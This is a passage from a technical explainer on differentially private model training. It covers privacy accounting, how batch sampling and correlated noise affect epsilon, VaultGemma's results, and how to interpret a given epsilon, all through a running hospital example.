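*Privacy accounting* turns these settings into a value of ε. All the methods add up the privacy loss, the log-ratio used in advanced composition, over the training steps, but they differ in how much information they keep about each step.

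Advanced composition uses only an ε and a δ for each step and ignores most of what is known about Gaussian noise. For these settings, Abadi and colleagues report that it gives a total ε of 9.34.

*Rényi differential privacy* records a set of averages instead. For each order α above 1 it limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions with Elena's record (P) and without it (Q), and also the same quantity with P and Q swapped:

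D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln(average of (P(y)/Q(y))^α over outputs y drawn from Q)

A higher order α gives more weight to rare outputs with very large ratios. For a fixed α, the divergences of successive steps add up. The program converts each total to ε by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), then keeps the α that gives the smallest ε. Abadi and colleagues' method, the *moments accountant*, tracks the same averages under another name.

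This calculation can be done by hand. When q is small, the divergence of one step is approximately α · q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2, which for the hospital is 0.0000032α. Over 10,000 steps it comes to 0.032α. At α = 20 that is about 0.65, and the conversion adds 11.5/19 = 0.61, so the total ε is 1.26. This agrees with the figure Abadi and colleagues publish for the same settings.

*Zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or zCDP, summarizes all the averages with one number ρ by requiring D_α ≤ ρα for every order α. A single use of Gaussian noise has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the values of ρ add up over repeated uses, so the total is easy to track. But at very high orders, the rare case in which a batch included Elena's record dominates the average. Because zCDP's requirement covers those orders too, it gets little benefit from random batches and suits methods that don't use them.

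A *privacy loss distribution* gives the probability of every possible value of the loss. To combine two steps, a program computes the distribution of the sum of their losses, usually with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for such sums. This gives nearly exact answers, whereas the conversion from Rényi divergence to ε and δ always loses a little accuracy. For the hospital, the total loss is so close to Gaussian that one can use the Gaussian trade-off curve with μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.25, which gives ε ≈ 0.95.

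| Method of accounting | ε after 10,000 steps | ε after 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced composition | 9.34 | 24.22 |
| Rényi (moments accountant) | 1.26 | 2.55 |
| Full loss distribution, Gaussian approximation | 0.95 | 2.0 |

All three rows describe the same training runs with the same noise. The better methods give a tighter bound on the same model's privacy loss, so the hospital can meet a given target with less noise. In the lower two rows, ε roughly doubles when the number of steps quadruples, the same square-root growth as for repeated counts.

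The choice of δ also matters. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the Rényi calculation gives about 1.4 instead of 1.26.

### When the code shuffles instead of sampling

The accounting above assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which every record enters every batch independently with probability q. Most training programs instead shuffle the records, cut them into batches of equal size and go through the batches in order. Abadi and colleagues stated that they did this for efficiency and assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier, and many developers followed them. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), which proves a lower limit on the noise that strong privacy requires, also states that most practical implementations still train on shuffled batches but report the privacy figures for Poisson sampling.

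Developers have good engineering reasons to shuffle records instead of picking them at random for each batch. Random picking is slow when the dataset is too big for a computer's memory, and some hardware, such as Google's TPU chips, needs batches of a fixed size. Developers generally assumed that the difference between the two methods was too small to matter.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that ε can be much larger with shuffling than with Poisson sampling. For one pass through the data with 10,000 steps, δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96 when computed from the privacy loss distribution, or below 3.43 with Rényi accounting. Shuffling gives an ε above 10.994, almost as bad as the 10.997 for going through the data in a fixed order. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

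This happens because, with fixed-size batches, the other patients' records can reveal which batch holds Elena's place. Suppose C = 1 and σ = 0.5, and every other patient's gradient contributes −1 to the sum for some weight while Elena's contributes +1. The guarantee has to cover this case, however unlikely. With b records per batch, the sum before noise is −b in every batch except the one that holds her place, where it is −b + 2 if her record is present and −b + 1 if the hospital has blanked it out.

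The attacker checks whether any noisy sum is more than 3.5 above −b. With her record, the noise in her batch has to exceed 1.5, or three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 runs. Without it, the noise has to exceed 2.5, or five standard deviations. Including the small chance that one of the other 9,999 batches passes, the test then succeeds about once in 3.3 million runs. It is about 4,500 times as likely to succeed with her record as without it, so ε must be at least 8.4. Chua and colleagues raise this lower bound to 10.994 by choosing a better threshold.

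Under Poisson sampling, Elena's inclusion in a batch is independent of the other patients' inclusion. Her record adds 1 to what the batch would have had without it. A sum as high as the one in this test then occurs with probability below 10⁻⁶, which δ allows for.

A follow-up paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to several passes, and its formulas can be used to calculate how shuffling affects the hospital's guarantee. Going through the file 100 times in a fixed order is equivalent to a single release with a noise multiplier of σ/√100 = 0.4, which gives ε = 13.2. If the hospital shuffles the file once and reuses that order for every pass, the paper's lower limit on ε is also 13.2. If it reshuffles before every pass, ε is at most 13.2, but researchers have no tight formula for it. A hospital that shuffled once and reported 0.95 would therefore greatly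 understate ε. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) examines the same discrepancy by attacking shuffled training runs.

### Better ways to pick batches

A hospital with 10,000 records can use Poisson sampling directly, since the whole file fits in memory. For larger datasets, Chua, Kumar and colleagues propose a truncated version. The program draws Poisson batches in parallel on many machines, trims any batch above a maximum size and pads smaller ones with blank records. Trimming changes the mechanism slightly, and a small addition to δ accounts for this. If the hospital planned for 100 records per batch and allowed up to 200, the addition would be less than 10⁻¹².

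They tested this on 46 million advertising records. At the same σ, shuffled and Poisson batches produced similarly accurate models. The researchers also compared the methods after giving Poisson sampling the noise its true guarantee requires and shuffling an optimistic estimate of the noise it needs. Poisson sampling then did better at small ε, and shuffling did slightly better at large ε. The main drawback of Poisson sampling is that short training runs miss many records, about 37% of them after one pass's worth of steps.

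*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise. For each pass, the program assigns every record to a batch at random, independently of the others. For the hospital, it would draw a number from 1 to 100 for each patient. Each pass uses every record exactly once, as with shuffling, but batch sizes vary, so knowing which batches the other patients are in no longer reveals Elena's. Models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling and the same amount of noise, and in practical settings the privacy was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

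The general version, *random allocation*, uses each record in exactly k of the t steps, chosen at random, so it never uses any record unusually often. Under Poisson sampling, the hospital would use a typical record between 80 and 120 times but a few records more often, and these cases weaken the guarantee. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) reports that in nearly all settings, random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling with the same noise and expected batch size.

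The privacy loss of random allocation was initially harder to calculate because the steps are no longer independent. A record that is in one batch can't be in the next batch of the same pass. Early analyses relied on simulation. Feldman and Shenfeld now compute the privacy loss distribution directly, in 0.012 seconds for one demanding case, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives explicit formulas for the trade-off curve.

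For the hospital's settings, with σ = 4, 100 passes and δ = 10⁻⁵, the choice looks like this:

| How the program forms batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | about 0.95 |
| Random allocation, one random batch per pass | about the same |
| Shuffling before every pass | not known exactly, at most 13.2 |
| Shuffling once and keeping the order | 13.2 |
| Fixed order | 13.2 |

### Correlated noise

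Random sampling isn't always possible. For example, a company that trains on data held on customers' phones can use only the phones that are switched on and connected. The main alternative is to take the batches in any order and add noise at each step that cancels some of the noise added earlier.

In DP-SGD, the program draws fresh noise at every step, and the errors build up in the weights. After 10,000 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation √10,000 = 100 times that of a single step's noise. Pillutla and colleagues give a simple scheme that reduces this buildup. If z_t is the fresh noise drawn at step t, the program adds z_t − λz_(t−1), which cancels a fraction λ of the fresh noise from the previous step. With λ = 0.99, the total after 10,000 steps contains the latest noise value in full but only 1% of each earlier one, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a single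 z.

An attacker can undo the cancellation. If the noisy gradients at the first two steps are g₁ + z₁ and g₂ + z₂ − 0.99z₁, the attacker can add 0.99 times the first to the second and get g₂ + 0.99g₁ + z₂. Continuing this way gives a series with independent noise at every step, but Elena's single gradient appears in it repeatedly, at strengths 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. The new sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squares of these strengths, about 7.1, so each z has to be 7.1 times as large as in DP-SGD to give the same guarantee.

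The total error is then 7.1 × 1.4 ≈ 10, compared with 100 for DP-SGD. Both figures assume that the program uses each record once, in any order, and gets no benefit from random sampling. More complex patterns of cancellation reduce the error further.

Correlated noise works because the weights depend on the running sum of the gradients, so errors in individual gradients matter less if they later cancel. In a 40-step illustration by Pillutla and colleagues, correlated noise gave worse estimates of single gradients than independent noise did (an average error of 1.70 against 1.10) but much better estimates of the running sums (2.34 against 6.02).

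Algorithms of this kind are called *DP-FTRL*, after the optimisation method "follow the regularised leader". The first version, in 2021, released noisy running totals of the gradients. In the general form, *matrix factorisation*, a table of numbers (the matrix) specifies how much of each earlier noise value to subtract at each step, and a computer searches for the table that gives the smallest error for a given guarantee. The training program needs only the number of times it can use each record and, for some patterns, how far apart those uses are. Google trains language models for its phone keyboard this way.

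*Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) notes that methods using correlated noise improve on DP-SGD when there is no amplification by sampling. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023), Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues proved that correlated noise outperforms independent noise for linear regression, by an amount that depends on the properties of the data.

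Random sampling and correlated noise can also work together. In *banded* matrix factorisation, the noise at each step cancels only noise from the previous b − 1 steps. If at least b steps separate any two uses of Elena's record, those uses never share correlated noise, which makes the analysis manageable. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (McKenna and Ganesh, 2026) calls this combination the current state of the art and introduces three ways of choosing batches. All three use each record a fixed number of times, keep the uses b steps apart and otherwise randomise the timing. Compared with the standard choice for banded noise, they cut the error in the running sums by a median factor of 1.54 and a maximum of 1.85.

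Two of their three methods need simulation for privacy accounting. The program draws random privacy losses and counts how often they are too large, which typically takes more than 1/δ draws. For the hospital, 1/δ is 100,000, but it could be billions for a very large dataset. McKenna and Ganesh make more than a million draws per second on one graphics processor. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) gives calculations that need no simulation.

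### Software

Few data holders need to write this code themselves, because libraries provide it. Balle and McKenna (2025) announced version 1.0 of JAX-Privacy, Google's open-source library for the JAX programming framework, in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. The library includes per-example clipping, independent and correlated noise, batch selection, accounting, and tools for testing the guarantee by attacking one's own model. Google used parts of it to train VaultGemma. Opacus is a similar library for PyTorch, and TensorFlow Privacy is one for TensorFlow.

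A library's accountant calculates ε for the sampling method the user names, but it can't check whether the data pipeline uses that method. Opacus has an option for Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that its figures assume Poisson sampling.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the final weights, the weights after every intermediate step and every noisy sum computed during training. The hospital could therefore publish all 10,000 intermediate versions of the model without increasing ε.

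The hospital can get a smaller ε for some simple models by keeping the intermediate versions secret. But Chua, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, who showed that for neural networks, publishing only the final weights gives no better guarantee in general, at least with Poisson sampling. Particular models may leak less than the proof allows, but nobody can rely on that without a further assumption about the training error.

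Under the post-processing rule, clinics can also query the model, compress it or fine-tune it on their own patients without changing Elena's ε. This guarantee does not cover the clinics' patients, since their records were not in the original training set. If the hospital trains the model further on its own file, the accountant has to add the new steps to the old ones.

Developers also routinely publish charts of a model's error on its training data. If a chart shows exact error values, the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover it, because the chart is a separate release.

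### The cost of tuning

The hospital also had to pick the settings C, σ, q, η and the number of steps. Developers usually do this by training several models and keeping the most accurate, so the choice depends on the records. If a learning rate of 0.1 gives a more accurate model than 0.05 only when Elena's record is in the file, a hospital that announces a rate of 0.1 reveals something about her, even though the final training run followed DP-SGD exactly.

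The simplest safe approach is to count every run as if the hospital had published it. Four runs of 10,000 steps with the settings above use as much of the privacy budget as one run of 40,000 steps, so the Rényi calculation gives an ε of 2.55 instead of 1.26. Twenty runs give about 6. The hospital must also choose the best model without looking at private data again. If it scores the models on a separate set of patients, those patients need protection too, for example by adding noise to the scores.

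Counting every run overstates the privacy loss, because the hospital publishes only one of the models. Abadi and colleagues cite a theorem on private selection that gives a smaller total. They also suggest reducing the number of runs. In their experiments, accuracy depended more on the batch size and noise level than on the structure of the network, and theory suggests a sensible range for the batch size. They fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters before training, since the usual formulas for total privacy loss can fail if the developer watches the results to decide when to stop or how much noise to add.

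The hospital can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by choosing its settings on public data, such as a research collection of de-identified records, and then training once on its own patients' records. The settings may not suit its patients perfectly, but they can't reveal anything about them.

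## How much accuracy and computing power does private training cost?

VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, provides the best single measure of how much accuracy private training loses and how much extra computing power it needs. Google trained the model from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion weights, which is small by current standards. Google also published the training settings, the test scores and the results of an attempt to extract training text.

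### VaultGemma

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) says the developers used the same 13-trillion-token text collection as the earlier and much larger Gemma 2 27B. It contains mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. They cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, treated each sequence as one record, and ran DP-SGD with trimmed and padded Poisson batches.

| Setting | Value |
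|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and the program used each one about four times on average. It therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 for every weight in the model. The usual rule for ordinary training is about 20 tokens per weight. A developer following that rule could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights using the same number of arithmetic operations.

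The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and Social IQA are multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and Social IQA covers everyday social situations. TriviaQA consists of factual questions with no answer options.

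| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | about 25 |
| Social IQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported | 33 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | near 0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma falls slightly short of that on the HellaSwag benchmark. Private training is only part of the reason it performs worse than Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe.

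To test memorisation, the developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, which differed by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none. This was despite its use of the older Gemma 2 recipe, which had led to more memorisation than Gemma 3's. A different attack might still find some memorised text, but ε and δ limit what any attack could learn about one sequence.

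No larger model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have appeared since. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a paper from November, still uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion weights, on thousands of machines, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's training library.

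### Why private training needs huge batches

In DP-SGD with batches of B records, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B for each weight. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets C to 1 and calls σ/B the *noise-batch ratio*.

The hospital's settings, σ = 4 and batches of 100 patients, give a ratio of 0.04. Every weight gets its own noise, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with 2,500 weights, that length is about 0.04 × 50 = 2. Clipping limits the average gradient to a length of at most 1, so the noise in each step is at least about twice as long as the gradient. VaultGemma's ratio is about 1.2 millionths, so its noise has a length of only about 0.04 even across a billion weights.

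In training without differential privacy, one step on 1,000 records helps a model about as much as ten steps on 100, up to a point. Under DP-SGD the larger batch is better, because the same noise is spread over ten times as many records. McKenna and colleagues argue that the ratio of noise to batch size largely determines how well a model of a given size learns in a given number of steps. In most practical settings, the privacy noise adds much more randomness to the gradient than the choice of records in the batch does.

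This assumption made the experiments feasible. McKenna and colleagues trained models of the BERT family, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. Every run used batches of 1,024 and either one of 18 noise levels or no noise. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of ε, batch size and number of records would have produced each noise level. This let them look up the best use of any given budget without training another model.

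The hospital can't push its ratio down indefinitely by enlarging its batches. Each patient would enter more of them, and σ would have to rise to keep ε the same. With the Gaussian approximation from the previous section, ε ≈ 0.95 and 10,000 steps, the figures are:

| Batch size | σ needed | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| 400 | 15.8 | 0.039 |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 400 quadruples the computation and gains almost nothing. By a rough rule that McKenna and colleagues take from earlier work, the gains start to fade at a batch size proportional to N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. That expression comes to about 97 for the hospital, which is therefore limited by its number of patients. For VaultGemma it comes to about 57 million, over a hundred times the batch Google used, so Google was limited by computing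 power.

Larger batches use computation that could otherwise go into a larger model, so the best private models are small. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best model for 10²² operations has about 100 million weights with privacy and 10 billion without. Extra computation also eventually stops helping. With 100 million people's records and ε = 1, the error levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights, and only more people or a larger ε would lower it much further. Ordinary training has not levelled off in this way at any scale tried so far.

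Relaxing ε has a limited benefit. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per weight is closer to its value at ε = 1 than to its value without noise. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

BERT models are small and don't write text, so it wasn't obvious that these results would carry over to larger models that do. The VaultGemma team refitted the scaling laws with a better treatment of the learning rate and predicted the final training error to within 1%. They also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the saved computation for larger batches.

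### A lower limit on the noise

Could a cleverer analysis let developers use much less noise? Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit on that hope. Suppose a program shuffles the records and goes through them once in M batches. Then at least one of the following must be true:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

κ (kappa) is the *separation*, the greatest distance between the mechanism's trade-off curve and the straight line for random guessing. It is 0 for perfect privacy and can't exceed 0.71. For M = 1,000, either σ is at least 0.27 or κ is at least 0.32.

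The proof constructs an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other patients' clipped gradients in each batch. Subtracting that sum from each update leaves 1,000 numbers, one per batch. Measured in units of C, each is noise with standard deviation σ, except that the number for Elena's batch is 1 higher if the hospital used her record. The attacker concludes that her record was used if the largest of the 1,000 numbers exceeds 1.

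If her record is there, the number for her batch exceeds 1 half the time, so the attack detects it at least half the time. If it isn't, a false alarm occurs only if at least one of the 1,000 noise values exceeds 1. At σ = 0.27, each value has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 1, so a false alarm occurs in about 10% of runs. The missed-detection rate is then about 45%, and the separation is at least (1 − 0.10 − 0.45)/√2 ≈ 0.32. With less noise, false alarms are even rarer.

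With Poisson sampling, which leaves some records out of a single pass, the limit on κ falls to about 0.20, but the threshold for σ stays the same.

Exceeding the threshold isn't enough for good privacy. For 50,000 images in batches of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.29, and Ertan and van Dijk calculate that ε at that noise is at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with exactly the threshold noise for each batch size. These are the results after 25 shuffled passes:

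| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

A careful developer would probably lose less accuracy, because the researchers tuned most of the settings for training without noise and didn't retune them for private training. The table also shows why the theorem doesn't rule out good private models. The theorem limits σ, but the accuracy loss depends on σ divided by the batch size. Larger batches needed more noise but lost less accuracy to it, although the largest left too few steps for even the model trained without noise to learn well. VaultGemma takes about 24,500 steps per pass, so the theorem's threshold for it is 0.22, and its σ of 0.614 is nearly three times that.

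The attacker in the proof knows far more than someone who downloads the finished model. Ertan and van Dijk therefore describe their result as a limit of the standard worst-case definition, and suggest that a weaker definition might permit less noise. But a weaker definition would give up the protection against unknown side information that makes the guarantee attractive.

### Rare patients and small groups

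A private model's average accuracy can look acceptable even when the model fails particular people. Suppose an ordinary model would have a 10% chance of predicting Elena's diagnosis correctly if trained without her record, and would be almost certain to get it right if trained with it. Under the hospital's guarantee of ε ≈ 0.95, including her record can raise a 10% chance to at most about 26%. This limit protects her privacy as the hospital intended, but it also means the model will probably be wrong about the next patient like her.

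For a group of ten similar patients, the same calculation uses ten times the ε and gives no useful limit, so the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning about them, though the noise and clipping still may. Groups with too few members to outweigh the noise lose the most accuracy. If a group makes up 2% of patients and the model's accuracy for it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

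Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. In a model that guessed gender from photographs, it widened the accuracy gap between black and white faces. But in 2023 Leonard Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind privately fine-tuned medical image classifiers that had first learned from other images, and found no larger gaps between demographic groups than in ordinary models. A hospital would have to measure accuracy for each group that matters, and those measurements would also use private records.

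Language models have a similar problem with rare facts. Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma essentially doesn't know it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models make more false statements instead of leaving such facts out.

In one test, models wrote Wikipedia articles from the titles alone, and a program split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, even though all of the real articles were written after its training ended. VaultGemma's training text probably included those articles, but private training on it gave the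 model almost no advantage over GPT-2.

Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including the 124 AI articles, which the model had not seen before.

| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
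| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 had no measurable benefit for the AI articles. The automated checker is imperfect, but five graduate students who rated the output on 30 of the AI topics also found more unsupported claims from the private model. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models often had better *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), while making more errors, so a hospital that checked only perplexity could miss those errors.

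This is probably because noise flattens the model's probabilities, so wrong words gain some of the right word's probability. In a separate test, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions in total. These thresholds come from a small dataset and would differ for another.

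### Starting from a public model

Most organisations can't afford to train a model like VaultGemma, and few have a billion people's records. They can start from a model that someone else trained on public data and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The model then has much less to learn from the private records, because its earlier training already covered the language and most of the subject.

In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model on internal code at the software company JetBrains, with and without differential privacy. The model, Mellum, has four billion weights and had already been trained on public code. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the noise also affects fewer weights. The private version was trained on 80,000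 examples, compared with eight million for the ordinary version, because training had to stop when the privacy budget ran out at ε ≈ 30.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Rating by another language model (0 to 1) | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines (0 to 1) | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
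| AUC of a membership attack | not reported | 0.901 | 0.606 |

Private fine-tuning kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement, depending on the measure. The drop in the attack's AUC is harder to interpret because the two models differ in both the amount of data and the noise.

The formal guarantee is also very weak, since an ε of 30 allows a probability ratio of about ten trillion. One pass over 80,000 examples in batches of 512 takes about 156 steps. Ertan and van Dijk's noise threshold for that many steps is σ = 0.31, and JetBrains used less noise than this, with σ = 0.275. If each example's gradient reached the clipping limit, Ertan and van Dijk's attacker could identify about half of the examples used in training while wrongly flagging about 2% of those that were not. A programmer who sees only the model's suggestions could identify far fewer. The evidence that this model protects privacy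 therefore comes mostly from one measured attack.

Public pretraining also changes the advice about model size, because a larger model can be the better choice once it has been pretrained on public data. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, reached a perplexity of 26.8 on restaurant and shop reviews after private fine-tuning at ε = 1. The paper's own method trains a model of 82 million weights to imitate a larger public one on text that the small model writes itself. The small model reached 41.7 at the looser ε = 2, an improvement on the 44.2 of an earlier method that used synthetic text.

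The choice of public data also affects how well a private model performs. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a way to use a small part of the privacy budget to find the mix of public sources that best suits the private task. For mathematical web text at ε = 1, this method lowered perplexity after fine-tuning by about 13% compared with an equal mix.

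### Is web data public?

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned this approach in a 2022 paper that researchers on both sides still cite. The main objection concerns the people whose data are in the pretraining text. Much of the web is material that people posted for other purposes or that others posted about them, and McKenna and colleagues point out that developers often collected it without explicit consent. The VaultGemma report, which cites the 2022 paper, argues that private fine-tuning does not protect this material. A model that memorised someone's phone number in pretraining may still reveal it after private fine-tuning, and calling the model "private" could give a false sense of security. The experiments in which fine-tuning led models to reproduce whole passages of books from their original training support this concern.

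A benchmark that stands in for private data understates the accuracy lost to private training if it resembles the web or was copied from it, because the public model has already learned most of the task. The GPT-J results fit this explanation. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave a small gain on science topics, which the pretraining data had probably covered, and none on AI products that did not exist when pretraining ended.

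The defence is that the hospital promised to protect its patients' records, not those of everyone on the web. Anyone can already download the public model, so the hospital's release exposes its patients only through the fine-tuning, and DP-SGD limits that exposure. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk for companies that want to fine-tune on their own data, likewise defines the threat as the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset. The guarantee is as rigorous as any other if the hospital states which data it covers. If a patient's story was also in the pretraining text, for example because she wrote about her illness on a forum, the guarantee does not cover that copy.

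The defence of public pretraining is strongest for a hospital whose notes have never been online, and weakest for a company that scraped the pretraining data itself and then advertises the result as private. Both sides agree that public pretraining improves accuracy, but it is uncertain how much it helps with notes unlike anything on the web. Berrada and colleagues' results on medical images are encouraging, but they may not carry over to models that write text, which have to get facts right in a way that an image classifier doesn't.

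The hospital could avoid the dispute by fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP-SGD, which would give both the web text and its patients' records a formal privacy guarantee. But it would start from a model that answers 11% of trivia questions correctly instead of 40%.

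## How much protection does a given epsilon provide?

The hospital's training program gives ε ≈ 0.95 with Poisson sampling. A larger ε would mean less noise and a more accurate model, so its managers have to decide how large is too large. Other organisations' choices give them little guidance:

| Release | ε | Most that one record can multiply a probability (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | 7.4 |
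| US 2020 census, state-level data | 10.6 | about 40,000 |
| JetBrains code-completion model | about 30 | about 10 trillion |

Steinke recommends an ε of about 1. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, note that companies often deploy mechanisms with an ε of 7 or more. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, describe "below 10" as a common rule of thumb in deep learning. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published in June 2026 by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, two of those researchers say they often need an ε of 5 to 10 to get useful results.

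The worst-case limit on an attacker's confidence offers almost no protection at large values of ε. For an attacker who starts out 50–50 on whether the hospital used Elena's record, the limit rises from 52.5% at ε = 0.1 to 99.9% at ε = 7. Yet Lowy and colleagues note that models with an ε of 8 or more have held up well against the best membership attacks. A tighter calculation closes part of the gap between the limit and these results without assuming anything about the attacker, but closing the rest requires assuming that attackers know little.

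### Better arithmetic against the same attacker

An ε quoted with a tiny δ describes the rarest outputs. The census figure comes with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and outputs that favour one dataset by a factor of 40,000 turn up less than once in a billion runs. The trade-off curve f describes the ordinary outputs too. Kulynych and colleagues use it to limit an attacker's success:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's best chance of being right without the release. Suppose the insurer wants to work out Elena's age group and knows everyone else's record. If the hospital trained the model without her record, the insurer would learn nothing new about her from the model, and its guess would be right with at most the baseline probability. When the hospital includes her record, the trade-off curve limits how far the probability of any event can rise, including the event that the insurer guesses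 correctly. The same argument applies to rebuilding a whole record or finding a description that fits only one patient, so one formula covers attribute inference, reconstruction and re-identification.

For the state-level census data, the upper bound calculated from ε alone is a rise of more than 99 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success in the worst case. An earlier method based on Rényi divergence lowers this bound to 73 points, and the trade-off curve lowers it to 52. Kulynych and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, limiting the worst-case rise to 15 points. For the same limit, the trade-off curve let them use about 20% less noise than the Rényi method, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

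The hospital's trade-off curve is close to the Gaussian curve with μ = 0.25, for which the formula becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + 0.25). The table applies this formula to a fact about Elena that has several equally likely values. The last column shows the results if the program went through the file in a fixed order, which would give ε = 13.2 and μ = 2.5.

| Possible values | Baseline | Limit from ε = 0.95 alone | Limit from the curve, ε = 0.95 | Limit from the curve, ε = 13.2 |
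|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 28% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 81% | 60% | 99.4% |

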